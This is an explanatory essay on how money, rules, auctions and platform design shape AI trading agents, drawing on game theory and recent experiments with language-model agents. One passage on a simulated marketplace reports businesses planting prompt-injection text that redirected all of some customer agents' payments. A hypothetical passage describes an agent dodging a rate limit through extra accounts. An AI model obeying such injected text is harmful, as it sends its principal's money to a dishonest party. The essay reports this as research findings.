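# How Money, Contracts, Infrastructure and Rules Constrain AI Agents in Markets

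## What is an institution, and how does it constrain an agent?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Some agents buy, sell and negotiate for a person or organisation, called their principal. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was an early agent that could do this, because it could use a web browser as people do, by typing, clicking and scrolling. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the systems developers are working towards, which would take an instruction as loose as "make a million dollars on a retail platform from a stake of $100,000" and plan and carry out the transactions themselves.

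Suppose a principal asks such an agent to buy a pair of running shoes. The agent can produce any sequence of clicks and keystrokes, but its options in the shop are much narrower. The order form has no field for proposing a lower price, so the agent cannot haggle. The card issuer will decline a charge above the card's limit. If the agent orders five pairs and sends four back, the shop may charge for the returns. Clicking "buy" puts the principal in debt to the shop, which a click can do only because there are shops, cards and rules of sale. All of these arrangements shape the agent's action space, which is the set of acts open to it at a given moment.

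Money, contracts, infrastructure and rules are institutions. An institution is a shared, lasting set of rules, together with whatever upholds them, that structures how many agents deal with one another. The economist Douglass North gave the idea its best-known form. North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction", and includes customs and taboos as well as laws. Together with ordinary economic limits, such as what a buyer can afford, these constraints define the "choice set", the options open to an agent. North (1992), in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, calls institutions the rules of the game and treats enforcement as part of them, whether it comes from conscience, retaliation by the injured party, or the courts.

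Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how fishers and irrigators govern shared resources, defined institutions as "prescriptions that humans use to organize all forms of repetitive and structured interactions". McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, quotes that definition and adds that institutions change the costs and benefits of actions people can already take, and also create options that nobody has alone. The word "constraint" tends to hide these new options, such as the buy button.

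North describes institutions as the rules and organisations as the players. People often confuse the two in everyday speech, calling a bank an institution when they mean the firm. The distinction matters especially for online marketplaces, because the company that writes a marketplace's rules is also a player that seeks profit.

The rules are also separate from the goals and abilities of the agents under them. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) treats what happens in a run as a function of the institution, the agents' capabilities, objectives, beliefs and ways of deciding, and chance. One can therefore ask whether a set of rules is coherent without knowing anything about the agents. Whether anyone can put the rules into practice also depends on the agents' capabilities, and how well the rules work depends on all of these factors. This separation is useful for AI agents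 because their training leaves their goals opaque. Hadfield and Koh conclude that nobody can be sure what such an agent is optimising.

### Two agents and one service

Game theory lets us state exactly what an institution changes. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, the information each has when choosing, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. For example, suppose two AI agents, A and B, work for different principals and share a database of freight prices that can answer only so many queries an hour. Each agent can either use the database moderately or flood it with queries. If both use it moderately, both get good answers, worth $3 to each. If both flood it, the database slows drastically and each gets $1. If only one floods it, that agent takes nearly all the capacity and gets $5, while the other gets nothing. The table lists A's payoff first.

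| | B is moderate | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A is moderate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B moderates, A gets $5 by flooding and $3 by moderating. If B floods, A gets $1 by flooding and nothing by moderating. A therefore does better by flooding whatever B does, and because the payoffs are symmetric, the same is true of B. Both flood, and each gets $1, although each would have got $3 if both had moderated. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual moderation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from $3 to $5 by switching to flooding. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent has malfunctioned, since each serves its principal as well as it can given what the other does, and more capable agents would also flood.

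An institution can alter any part of this game, though not every alteration helps. The operator of the service could change the players by admitting only A, which would then take $5 while B got nothing. It could change the information by publishing a live log of queries. In a single round the log makes no difference, because B still floods even if it sees A's choice first, and A, expecting this, floods too. Information matters when the same agents meet repeatedly, because B can then respond to A's flooding in later rounds. North argues that cooperation is usually worthwhile when play repeats, the players are few and each knows the others' past conduct, and that it is hard to sustain when any of these conditions is missing. A large market of anonymous software agents may lack all three. The agents could also promise each other moderation, but a promise doesn't change the payoffs unless something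 like a contract penalizes breaking it.

### A limit, a fine and a right

Suppose the operator installs a rate limit, so that the service ignores every query beyond a moderate number per hour. Flooding is then no longer in either agent's action space, so only one combination of actions remains, and each agent gets $3. Making a forbidden act impossible in this way is called regimentation. It works whatever the agents want and however badly they reason. But the operator has to control every route into the service and define flooding in terms a machine can apply. An agent can still get around the limit by opening a second account under another name, because the limit applies to each account separately.

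The operator could instead leave flooding possible, detect it every time, and charge the flooder a fine of F dollars. This is enforcement, because the act stays in the action space but carries a penalty. In North's terms, it raises the cost of defection. If the other agent moderates, flooding now earns 5 − F dollars, which is less than the $3 from moderating when F is above 2. If the other agent floods, moderating earns $0 and flooding earns 1 − F dollars, so moderating is better when F is above 1. A fine above $2 therefore makes moderation each agent's best choice whatever the other does. Both agents then earn $3, and neither pays the fine.

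With a smaller fine of 50 cents, both agents keep flooding and end up poorer, with 50 cents each. At $1.50, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, flooding or being moderate, so the game gains equilibria in which one agent floods and nets $3.50 while the other gets nothing. Even a large fine works only on an agent that treats it as a loss, and it must be larger still where detection is uncertain.

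The third possibility is to create a right. The operator divides the service's capacity into two slots, gives one to each agent, and keeps a register of who holds them. One slot entitles its holder to moderate use, two slots to the whole capacity, and a holder may sell a slot. A and B can now own, offer and buy slots, none of which was possible in the original game. Rules that create new kinds of act are constitutive rules, which "make possible new forms of behavior", as the philosopher John Searle writes in *Constitutive Rules*. He contrasts them with regulative rules, which govern behaviour that already exists. A speed limit is regulative because people could drive before it was introduced, while the rules of chess are constitutive because nobody could checkmate without them.

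With the original payoffs, A and B have no reason to use the new acts. A second slot would raise A's payoff from $3 to $5, so A would pay at most $2 for it, but B would lose $3 by selling. Now suppose A's principal has an urgent shipment, which raises the value to A of sole use of the service from $5 to $9 for this hour. The second slot is then worth $6 to A and still $3 to B, so any price between those amounts leaves both better off. The table compares the arrangements for that hour, with a fine of $3 and a slot price of $4.

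| Arrangement | What happens | A gets | B gets | Operator collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Both flood | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate limit | Both are moderate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fine of $3 | A floods and pays | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Tradable slots | A buys B's slot for $4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The rate limit blocks the urgent job along with the wasteful ones. The fine lets the urgent job through but leaves B worse off. The sale lets it through and pays B for giving up its slot, but it requires more. The agents need a means of payment and a way to find a price, and the register needs a gate that blocks agents without a slot, since a slot would otherwise be worthless. The right to a slot therefore depends on regimentation. Like the shoe shop, most working institutions are mixtures of this kind.

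One can describe the slot system without the word "own". The gate admits traffic from whichever agent the register lists, and the register changes when the listed agent sends a certain message. Some philosophers conclude that constitutive rules are ordinary if-then rules plus a convenient vocabulary, which Searle denies. The disagreement matters little for the game, because on either account A and B have a move with an effect that no earlier move had. But the vocabulary is useful for recording differences that a log of technical events can miss. Gurney and Morstatter ran the same 64 route-planning tasks under three sets of rules. The computations were identical down to the completion times, but the runs differed in who owned the planning skill, who owed the work and who received the payment. The simulation demonstrates that software can represent and run such differences. It was not designed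 to test whether any of the three arrangements is more efficient, or how agents with something to gain would behave under them.

### Social laws and electronic institutions

Computer scientists came to these questions through robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) wrote *On social laws for artificial agent societies* with a plan in mind to fill a Stanford building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could script all the robots, but would have to rewrite the scripts whenever one joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate or appeal to a central controller whenever they were about to collide, but they might have to do so at every step. A social law avoids both problems. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

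In their formal model, a constraint pairs an action with a condition and forbids the action in every state where the condition holds. A social law is a set of such constraints. The rate limit fits this form, and so does a gentler rule that forbids flooding only while another agent's queries are waiting. A law counts as useful if, for any two states that matter to the designer, an agent has a lawful plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other whatever the other agents do. Each added restriction makes plans more reliable because the other agents become more predictable, but it also leaves fewer actions to plan with.

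Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws for robots show how much the choice of restriction matters. On a square grid with n rows and n columns, robots that cannot sense one another can avoid every collision by following a single snaking loop through all the points. But a robot may then have to tour the whole grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach a neighboring point. If robots can see one step away, a law with one-way streets and first-come-first-served junctions lets them travel close to their best routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They found it somewhat reassuring that a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the system starts.

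The theory assumed that every programmer obeys, but Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that obeying some laws may be irrational when different designers build the agents. If all other robots keep right, a robot that drives on the left gains nothing and causes collisions, so the traffic law is a Nash equilibrium and needs little enforcement. But an agent that floods while the other is moderate gains $2, so a social law of moderation without a gate or fine to enforce it would collapse as soon as one designer noticed.

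*Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes electronic institutions as the computational counterparts of traditional institutions. Its examples include MASFIT, a system that let software agents bid in Spanish fish auctions alongside the human buyers in the hall. These were Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody takes the lot. A buyer could use any number of agents, in several ports at once, but the institution attached to each agent a program called a governor. The institution owned the governor, which controlled all information passing between the agent and the auction. The agent's owner decided its bidding strategy. At the time of writing, the system worked and was in trials with users, but it was not yet in commercial use.

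Constitutive rules matter a good deal in such a system because an agent there acts only by sending messages. Noriega uses these rules to tie a message to its effects outside the computer, so that a string of characters sent at the right moment binds a buyer to pay for a box of fish. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) turned the approach into a full specification, which models an institution as a network of scenes, such as registration, auction and payment. Each scene has roles and a protocol that fixes which messages an agent in a given role may send and when. Agents can move between scenes only along permitted paths. Each agent still decides whether to take part and what to say within those limits.

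Related research on normative multi-agent systems treats rules as something that agents can represent, reason about and break, which makes explicit the designer's choice between a gate and a penalty. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, ask how a designer can ensure that agents comply. They treat each answer, such as regimentation (making violations impossible) or enforcement (penalising them), as a different transformation of a game. For example, the rate limit deletes a row and a column of the payoff table, while the fine subtracts F from some of its entries.

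*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to agents built on language models. Beside regimentation and enforcement, it lists a third task, meta-governance, which means revising the rules in response to failures that appear in the system as a whole. For the freight-price service, that would include deciding what to do after discovering that A has opened four accounts and is drawing four moderate shares.

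## How much of a market's outcome comes from its rules?

The rate limit on the freight-price service works on any agent, however badly it reasons. Trading rules are looser because they let buyers and sellers choose their prices. To test how much the result depends on the traders' skill, economists can keep the rules and replace the traders with programs that have no skill. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, using programs that picked prices at random, and found that the market could work almost as well as it did with people.

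### Traders that bid at random

The market was a double auction, the format that most stock exchanges use. Buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks whenever they like. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand at any moment, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Each buyer privately knows the good's value to it, which is the most it could pay without a loss, and each seller privately knows its cost, which is the least it could accept without one.

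Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Six students bought and six sold a fictitious good whose supply and demand curves crossed at a price between $82 and $86. None of them knew the curves, yet prices quickly settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place and wanted them to compete against one by their teachers, Gode and Sunder. The teachers' program had one line of code. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory and did not learn, and its only restriction was that it could not propose a price that would lose it money.

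Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain that any set of trades could have produced. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price doesn't affect this gain, because each extra dollar the buyer pays is a dollar the seller receives. When twelve copies of the one-line program traded with one another, prices fluctuated more than they had with the students, but efficiency was about 99%, virtually the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder were convinced that a bug in their software explained the result, and they spent months looking for one.

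Without the no-loss limit, random traders' efficiency averaged 90.0, 90.0, 76.7, 48.8 and 86.0% in five markets with different supply and demand, according to a table in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). With the limit, it was close to 100%.

### Three buyers and three sellers

A small example shows why random bids do so well. Three buyers value a good at $10, $7 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $2, $5 and $8. Each wants to trade one unit. The total gain is largest when the $10 and $7 buyers trade with the $2 and $5 sellers. The buyers' values add up to $17 and the sellers' costs to $7, so the gain is $10. At a price of $6, exactly these four would want to trade, so $6 is an equilibrium price.

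Now suppose a randomly drawn buyer and seller meet, and each names a random price. They trade if the bid is at least the ask, and the meetings continue until no more trades are possible. If any price from $0 to $12 is allowed, every pair is equally likely to agree, and eventually everybody trades. The total gain is $21 − $15 = $6, an efficiency of 60%.

With the no-loss limit, a buyer with value v bids between 0 and v, and a seller with cost c asks between c and 12. They can trade only if both prices fall between c and v, and when both do, the bid is higher than the ask half the time. The chance of a trade at one meeting is therefore (v − c)² / (2v(12 − c)). The table gives each pair's gain, with this chance in brackets.

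| | Seller with cost $2 | Seller with cost $5 | Seller with cost $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer with value $10** | $8 (32%) | $5 (18%) | $2 (5%) |
| **Buyer with value $7** | $5 (18%) | $2 (4%) | no trade |
| **Buyer with value $4** | $2 (5%) | no trade | no trade |

The pair with the most to gain is the most likely to agree, even though neither trader is trying to gain anything, because a high value leaves more room for high bids. Across every possible order of trades, the market reaches full efficiency 77% of the time, 70% efficiency 18% of the time and 60% efficiency the other 5%, for an average of about 93%. The no-loss limit therefore makes the bad outcome rare, though still possible. In a larger example, Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, pairs five buyers with five sellers so that nobody loses, but the market captures only a third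 of the possible gain.

The double auction has further rules that make such pairings less likely, and Sunder estimates what they contribute. Suppose one unit is for sale, one buyer values it at $1, and a large crowd of other buyers each value it at β dollars, where β is less than 1. If the seller picks a buyer at random, someone in the crowd almost certainly gets the unit, and efficiency can be close to zero. Now suppose that the highest bid wins, that bids are binding, and that each buyer bids at random between zero and their own value. The highest bid from a large crowd is very nearly β, so the $1 buyer loses with probability β. When that happens, efficiency falls by 1 − β. The expected loss is therefore β(1 − β), which is never more than a quarter, so the two rules guarantee an expected efficiency of at least 75%.

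Sunder calculates that letting sellers make asks as well raises the floor to 81%, assuming traders can keep trying. If the auction ends after one round, the floor is only 50%, because a buyer and a seller who could both profit often fail to name compatible prices the first time.

### Who enforces the limit on losses?

Efficiency is only one of the things people want from a market, and random traders do less well on prices. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that their average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Random traders can deal only at prices where the range of bids overlaps the range of asks (Cliff, 2008, *Market-Based Systems*), and their average price depends on the shape of that overlap. In the three-by-three market, the bids and asks are mirror images around $6, so the average price is right. But suppose all the sellers had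 a cost of $5 and outnumbered the buyers. Competition should drive the price down to $5, but almost all random asks are above $5, and so are the trades. *Time Matters* (2021) also uses a flat supply curve like this as its example of failure.

Cliff and Bruten's solution was a slightly more sophisticated program that adjusts its profit margin in response to the prices others bid, ask and accept. Its prices were significantly closer to those of human traders.

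Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that random traders' prices converge at all. In their simulations the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. Their more important objection is that Gode and Sunder treated the limit on losses as part of the market's discipline, like a rule that buyers must be able to pay. A market can check whether a buyer has the money but not what the good is worth to the buyer, so no real market could enforce the limit. On this view the limit is rational behaviour that the experimenters built into the traders, and the experiment shows that this much rationality is essential. Tubaro largely agrees, but points out that avoiding losses is far from maximising profit.

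Gjerstad and Shachat are right about human buyers. But a software agent also has a principal, who often knows what the good is worth and can set a ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, for example with a card limit. The principal then limits losses by regimentation, so the limit doesn't have to come from the marketplace or the agent's own judgement, though the principal has to get the value right.

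Another of the original market's rules can determine whether traders' intelligence helps the market as a whole. Each trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so everyone drew new prices, as Modeling Commons' *Zero Intelligence Trading Updated* notes. Without this rule, according to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the double auction efficient, and traders that learn do much better than random ones. With the rule, learning slightly reduces efficiency.

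### Language models under five trading rules

Language models are neither random nor reliably rational, so the result for one-line programs may not carry over to them. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this by giving the same models the same values and costs under different rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome was three trades with a total gain of 120, at a price between 65 and 70. Each agent knew only its own value or cost and the history of earlier periods. The software capped bids at the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost to that cost, so the agents could not trade at a loss.

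In the call market, everyone submitted a sealed bid or ask, and a computer matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the posted-offer market, sellers named take-it-or-leave-it prices and buyers chose among them. The posted-bid market reversed these roles. In the continuous double auction, agents arrived one at a time in random order and could accept an offer or post one. In bilateral bargaining, the software paired buyers and sellers at random, and each side made a single proposal. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each rule. The table shows efficiency in per cent.

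| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Rules matter here, but so do models, and the combination matters most. Gemini was perfect in the call market but the worst of the four models in the continuous double auction, where Claude Sonnet did best. Roughly, the trading rule alone accounts for about 32% of the variance in the twenty results, and the model alone for about 22%. The other 46% depends on which model met which rule, although some of that is chance, since each result rests on only ten markets.

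The double auction's 71.5% and the 99% that random programs achieved came from markets with different rules and different supply and demand. Chupilkin's agents had one turn each per period, while Gode and Sunder's could bid repeatedly, which is one of the features that Sunder found most valuable. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether language models trade worse than random programs. It does suggest that results can depend heavily on a detail of the rules, even when both markets are called double auctions.

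The effects of the rules and the agents' choices are easier to separate in bilateral bargaining. If every agent had stated its true value or cost, random pairing would have produced an average gain of 101.25 out of 120, or 84%. The pairing rule caused the loss of the other 16%, which agents could not have recovered by naming different prices. The agents averaged 56%, so they lost another 28 points by holding out for better prices than their partners would give. Gemini reached 81%, close to the 84% limit.

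The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side posting prices made such attractive offers that it gave away most of the gains. This matters to a principal whose agent sells at posted prices, but the efficiency figures don't show it.

### When price is not the issue

Some markets have to match people with places, such as pupils with schools, without using prices to decide who goes where. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. One of its best-known products is deferred acceptance, a procedure for such markets. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats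 until no one has a new application to make. The result is stable, meaning no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. The procedure is also strategy-proof for applicants, meaning none of them can do better by lying about their preferences.

People often lie about their preferences anyway, because they do not see that honesty is their best strategy or do not trust the procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several such procedures with free negotiation between language-model agents, in markets framed as hiring, high-school admissions and nursery places. The procedures generally gave more stable and more efficient results than negotiation. The agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

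That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse institutions designed for people. But the agents' honesty did not vary with the incentives as the theory predicts. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure in which participants exchange places in rings, did not always produce more honesty than a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. If agents are honest out of habit, a designer cannot rely on the same behaviour from a model with different training, or from one whose principal has told it to manipulate the system.

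### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

The experiments described so far let each agent choose from only a few actions. Shopping on a real platform also involves finding sellers, asking them questions and judging their answers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole process on a simulated platform built at Microsoft, where assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for restaurants or building contractors.

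An agent registers with the platform and can then request a list of the five supported actions: search for businesses, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment and receive messages. Customers' agents search and pay, while businesses' agents wait for an enquiry and then make proposals. A payment has to name the proposal it accepts, so an agent can pay only after another agent has made a proposal. The platform had no refunds or reviews, though its designers made them easy to add.

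The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order that met all of these requirements was worth twice the items' average price, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes usually cost $12 in total, a complete order was worth $24. An agent that paid $11 for one gained $13, while an agent that paid $9 to a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating lost $9. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and losses to measure consumer welfare.

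Search quality made a large difference. In one condition, the platform gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, and the agent only had to make enquiries and choose. GPT-4.1 came very close to the best possible result, and several other models did well. In the more realistic condition, agents wrote their own queries and went through pages of ten results. The leading commercial models fell further short of the best possible result, and the performance of some smaller open models dropped sharply. The leading models still did better than a buyer who knew every menu and price but nothing about amenities, so talking to the businesses helped.

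Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched more widely but did not make good use of what it found. It contacted over a hundred businesses, and welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to the web page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*.

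Part of the trouble was that agents usually accepted the first proposal to arrive. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but the ratio in their mildest case was only 4.5. In that case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

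An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these shares alone do not measure the harm to customers. Customers are harmed when the first offer is worse than a later one. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened with long search results, where agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and so received more bad early offers. A preference for first offers would also give businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, much as traders on stock exchanges compete for speed.

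A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying a second faster by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. Sunder's analysis supports this approach, since auctions with random traders do better when they collect bids and then rank them than when they take the first acceptable bid. Customers would wait a little longer, and an agent might still favour whichever offer it read first. However, the order of businesses in search results had little effect on the leading models, which suggests that they can compare options that arrive together.

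Other weaknesses came more clearly from the agent. Some businesses put false credentials in their descriptions, or text posing as instructions to the customer's agent, which is known as prompt injection. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-4o, prompt injection could redirect every payment to the dishonest business. The platform let businesses write what they liked about themselves, and how vulnerable customers were under that rule depended on the model.

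### Better agents in the same market

Efficiency measures the total gain, so a market can be efficient while one group of traders does badly. Cliff describes experiments at IBM in 2001 in which programs and people traded in the same double auction under the same rules. The programs took more of the gain. Cliff and Bruten's program scored 1.03 on average and the people 0.88, where 1 is roughly what a trader would earn at the equilibrium price.

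Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked for the same effect among language models trading real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings and bargained with one another on Slack. They had no set bargaining procedure, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its user already owned.

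Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an equal chance of getting Opus or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so any consistent difference between the two groups would come from the model. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One employee's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

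The price estimates may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding keen buyers rather than at bargaining, because the agents chose whom to deal with. Its user was better off either way. The participants were also colleagues in a friendly market, and strangers with more at stake might exploit a weak agent more.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, while Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the weaker agent's instructions probably would not have helped, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

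### What newer models would change

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are far more capable and may well make fewer of the mistakes that Bansal and colleagues saw. The percentages are evidence of what can go wrong in such markets, but poor forecasts of how often it will go wrong now.

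Better models cannot remove a limit set by the rules. Random pairing would still cap Chupilkin's bargaining market at 84% on average, and a customer's agent on Microsoft's platform still could not ask for a refund. In the call market, three of the four models already reached more than 90%, so a better agent could add little to the total. Agents have the most room to improve in formats like the continuous double auction, where they must decide whether to accept or wait.

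The division of the gains, by contrast, depends on how good an agent is relative to its counterpart. If every principal moved to a better model at the same time, many of the missed deals might disappear without anyone gaining a bargaining advantage. In practice, some will pay for the best model and others will use whatever comes free with their phone. Where agents haggle freely, the better agent is likely to keep getting the better deal, but a marketplace can reduce this advantage by leaving less to bargaining, as a call market does when it sets prices by formula.

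## What does money let agents do that barter does not?

Every market in the experiments above used money, except the matching procedures. Without it the agents would have had to barter, which can fail even when everyone would gain from trading.

Suppose agent A has spare computing time and wants translations, agent B has translations and wants freight data, and agent C has freight data and wants computing time. No two of them can make a swap that gives both what they want, because B has no use for computing time, C has none for translations and A has none for freight data. They lack a double coincidence of wants, in which each side of a swap has what the other wants. If A has $10, all three can get what they want. A pays B $10 for translations, B pays C $10 for freight data, and C pays A $10 for computing time, which returns the $10 to A.

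A could also get its translations by barter if it traded its computing time to C for freight data, then traded the data to B. Freight data would be a medium of exchange, something a trader accepts in order to pass it on. But A would have to know what B wants and count on B still wanting it an hour later.

Double coincidences quickly become rare as a group grows. If each of N agents wants the good of one other agent, chosen at random, the chance that that agent wants the first agent's good in return is 1 in N − 1. The match is certain with two agents, but its chance is 1 in 7 with eight and 1 in 99 with a hundred.

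### One price list and one budget

Barter also needs more prices. A hundred goods form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, each with its own exchange ratio. If one good serves as the unit, 99 prices are enough, and the other ratios follow by division. If an hour of computing costs $2 and a translation $6, a translation is worth three hours of computing. Software can easily store 4,950 ratios, but they have to be discovered through actual offers, and most pairs would attract very few. A unit other than money, such as an hour of computing time, would shorten the list just as much.

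Money adds acts to an agent's action space. It splits a swap into a sale and a purchase, which can involve different partners on different days, so an agent can buy from a seller who wants nothing it has. The agent can also save by selling computing time, which can't be stored, and keeping the money. And it can pay many creditors in money instead of finding the goods each one needs. These acts depend on constitutive rules, since moving a number between accounts pays for something only where people treat it as payment.

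The same account also limits the agent. If the payment system rejects overdrafts, an agent with $100 cannot spend $101, which is an example of regimentation. If data sets are $20 and translations are $5, it can buy five data sets, twenty translations or a mix of the two, and each data set it buys leaves it with money for four fewer translations. A bartering agent can also trade only what it has, but money puts all purchases under a single limit, so a card limit works even when the principal cannot foresee what the agent will buy. The limit does not restrict free acts, such as sending a thousand enquiries.

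### How a medium of exchange arises

An agent accepts money because it expects others to accept it later. In 1989 the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright modeled how such expectations can sustain themselves. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains and simulates their model, which has three goods and three equally common types of trader. If the goods are salt, grain and ice, from easiest to hardest to store, the types are as follows.

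| Produces | Wants to consume |
|---|---|
| Grain | Salt |
| Ice | Grain |
| Salt | Ice |

Each trader can store one unit of one good and meets one other trader at random in each period. No swap between two types gives both the good they want. But an ice producer, which never consumes salt, can trade its ice to a salt producer for salt, keep the salt until it meets a grain producer, and then exchange it for grain. Salt serves as money in this equilibrium because it has the lowest storage cost.

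A good that is more expensive to store can also circulate as money. A grain producer that keeps its grain can get salt only from an ice producer carrying salt, and it has a one-in-six chance of meeting one each period. If it accepted ice, it could trade with any salt producer, and its chance of meeting one would be one in three. A patient grain producer will therefore accept ice if the extra storage costs less than a sixth of what consuming salt is worth to it. If that is worth $12, the extra storage must cost less than $2.

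Fiat money, such as a paper note or an entry in an account, has no use of its own. A trader is better off accepting it if everyone else does and refusing it if nobody else does, so universal acceptance and universal refusal can both be equilibria. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (2018) shows that an economy can also go through a long middle phase in which only some traders prefer fiat money to goods, before everyone does.

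Kiyotaki and Wright's traders are fully rational. In 1990 Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent replaced them with simple learning programs that chose among if-then rules such as "offer salt for ice". Each rule had a score based on its average earnings, and the program followed the rule with the highest score. When a program consumed something, part of the reward went to the rules behind the trades that had made this possible. Starting with equal or random scores, the programs learned to use the good with the lowest storage cost as money. They also learned to accept worthless tokens, which offered an immediate advantage because they had no storage cost.

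Many sociologists and some economists doubt that money began as a remedy for barter. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (Ferraciolli and Araújo, 2025) reviews their arguments. The sociologist Geoffrey Ingham regards money as promises to pay, and thinks its essential functions are measuring and settling debts. Others emphasise the power of states to demand taxes in tokens they issue. Even if these critics are right about money's origin, Kiyotaki and Wright's model could still explain why traders continue to accept it.

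### Could a shared ledger replace money?

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, argues that a record of past transactions could do the same job as money. John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. George learns from the money only that John gave something up earlier. If George could look up every past transaction, he could give John bananas because John had given Paul apples, and refuse anyone who had given nothing. Each trader would have an imaginary balance that rose when they gave goods and fell when they received them.

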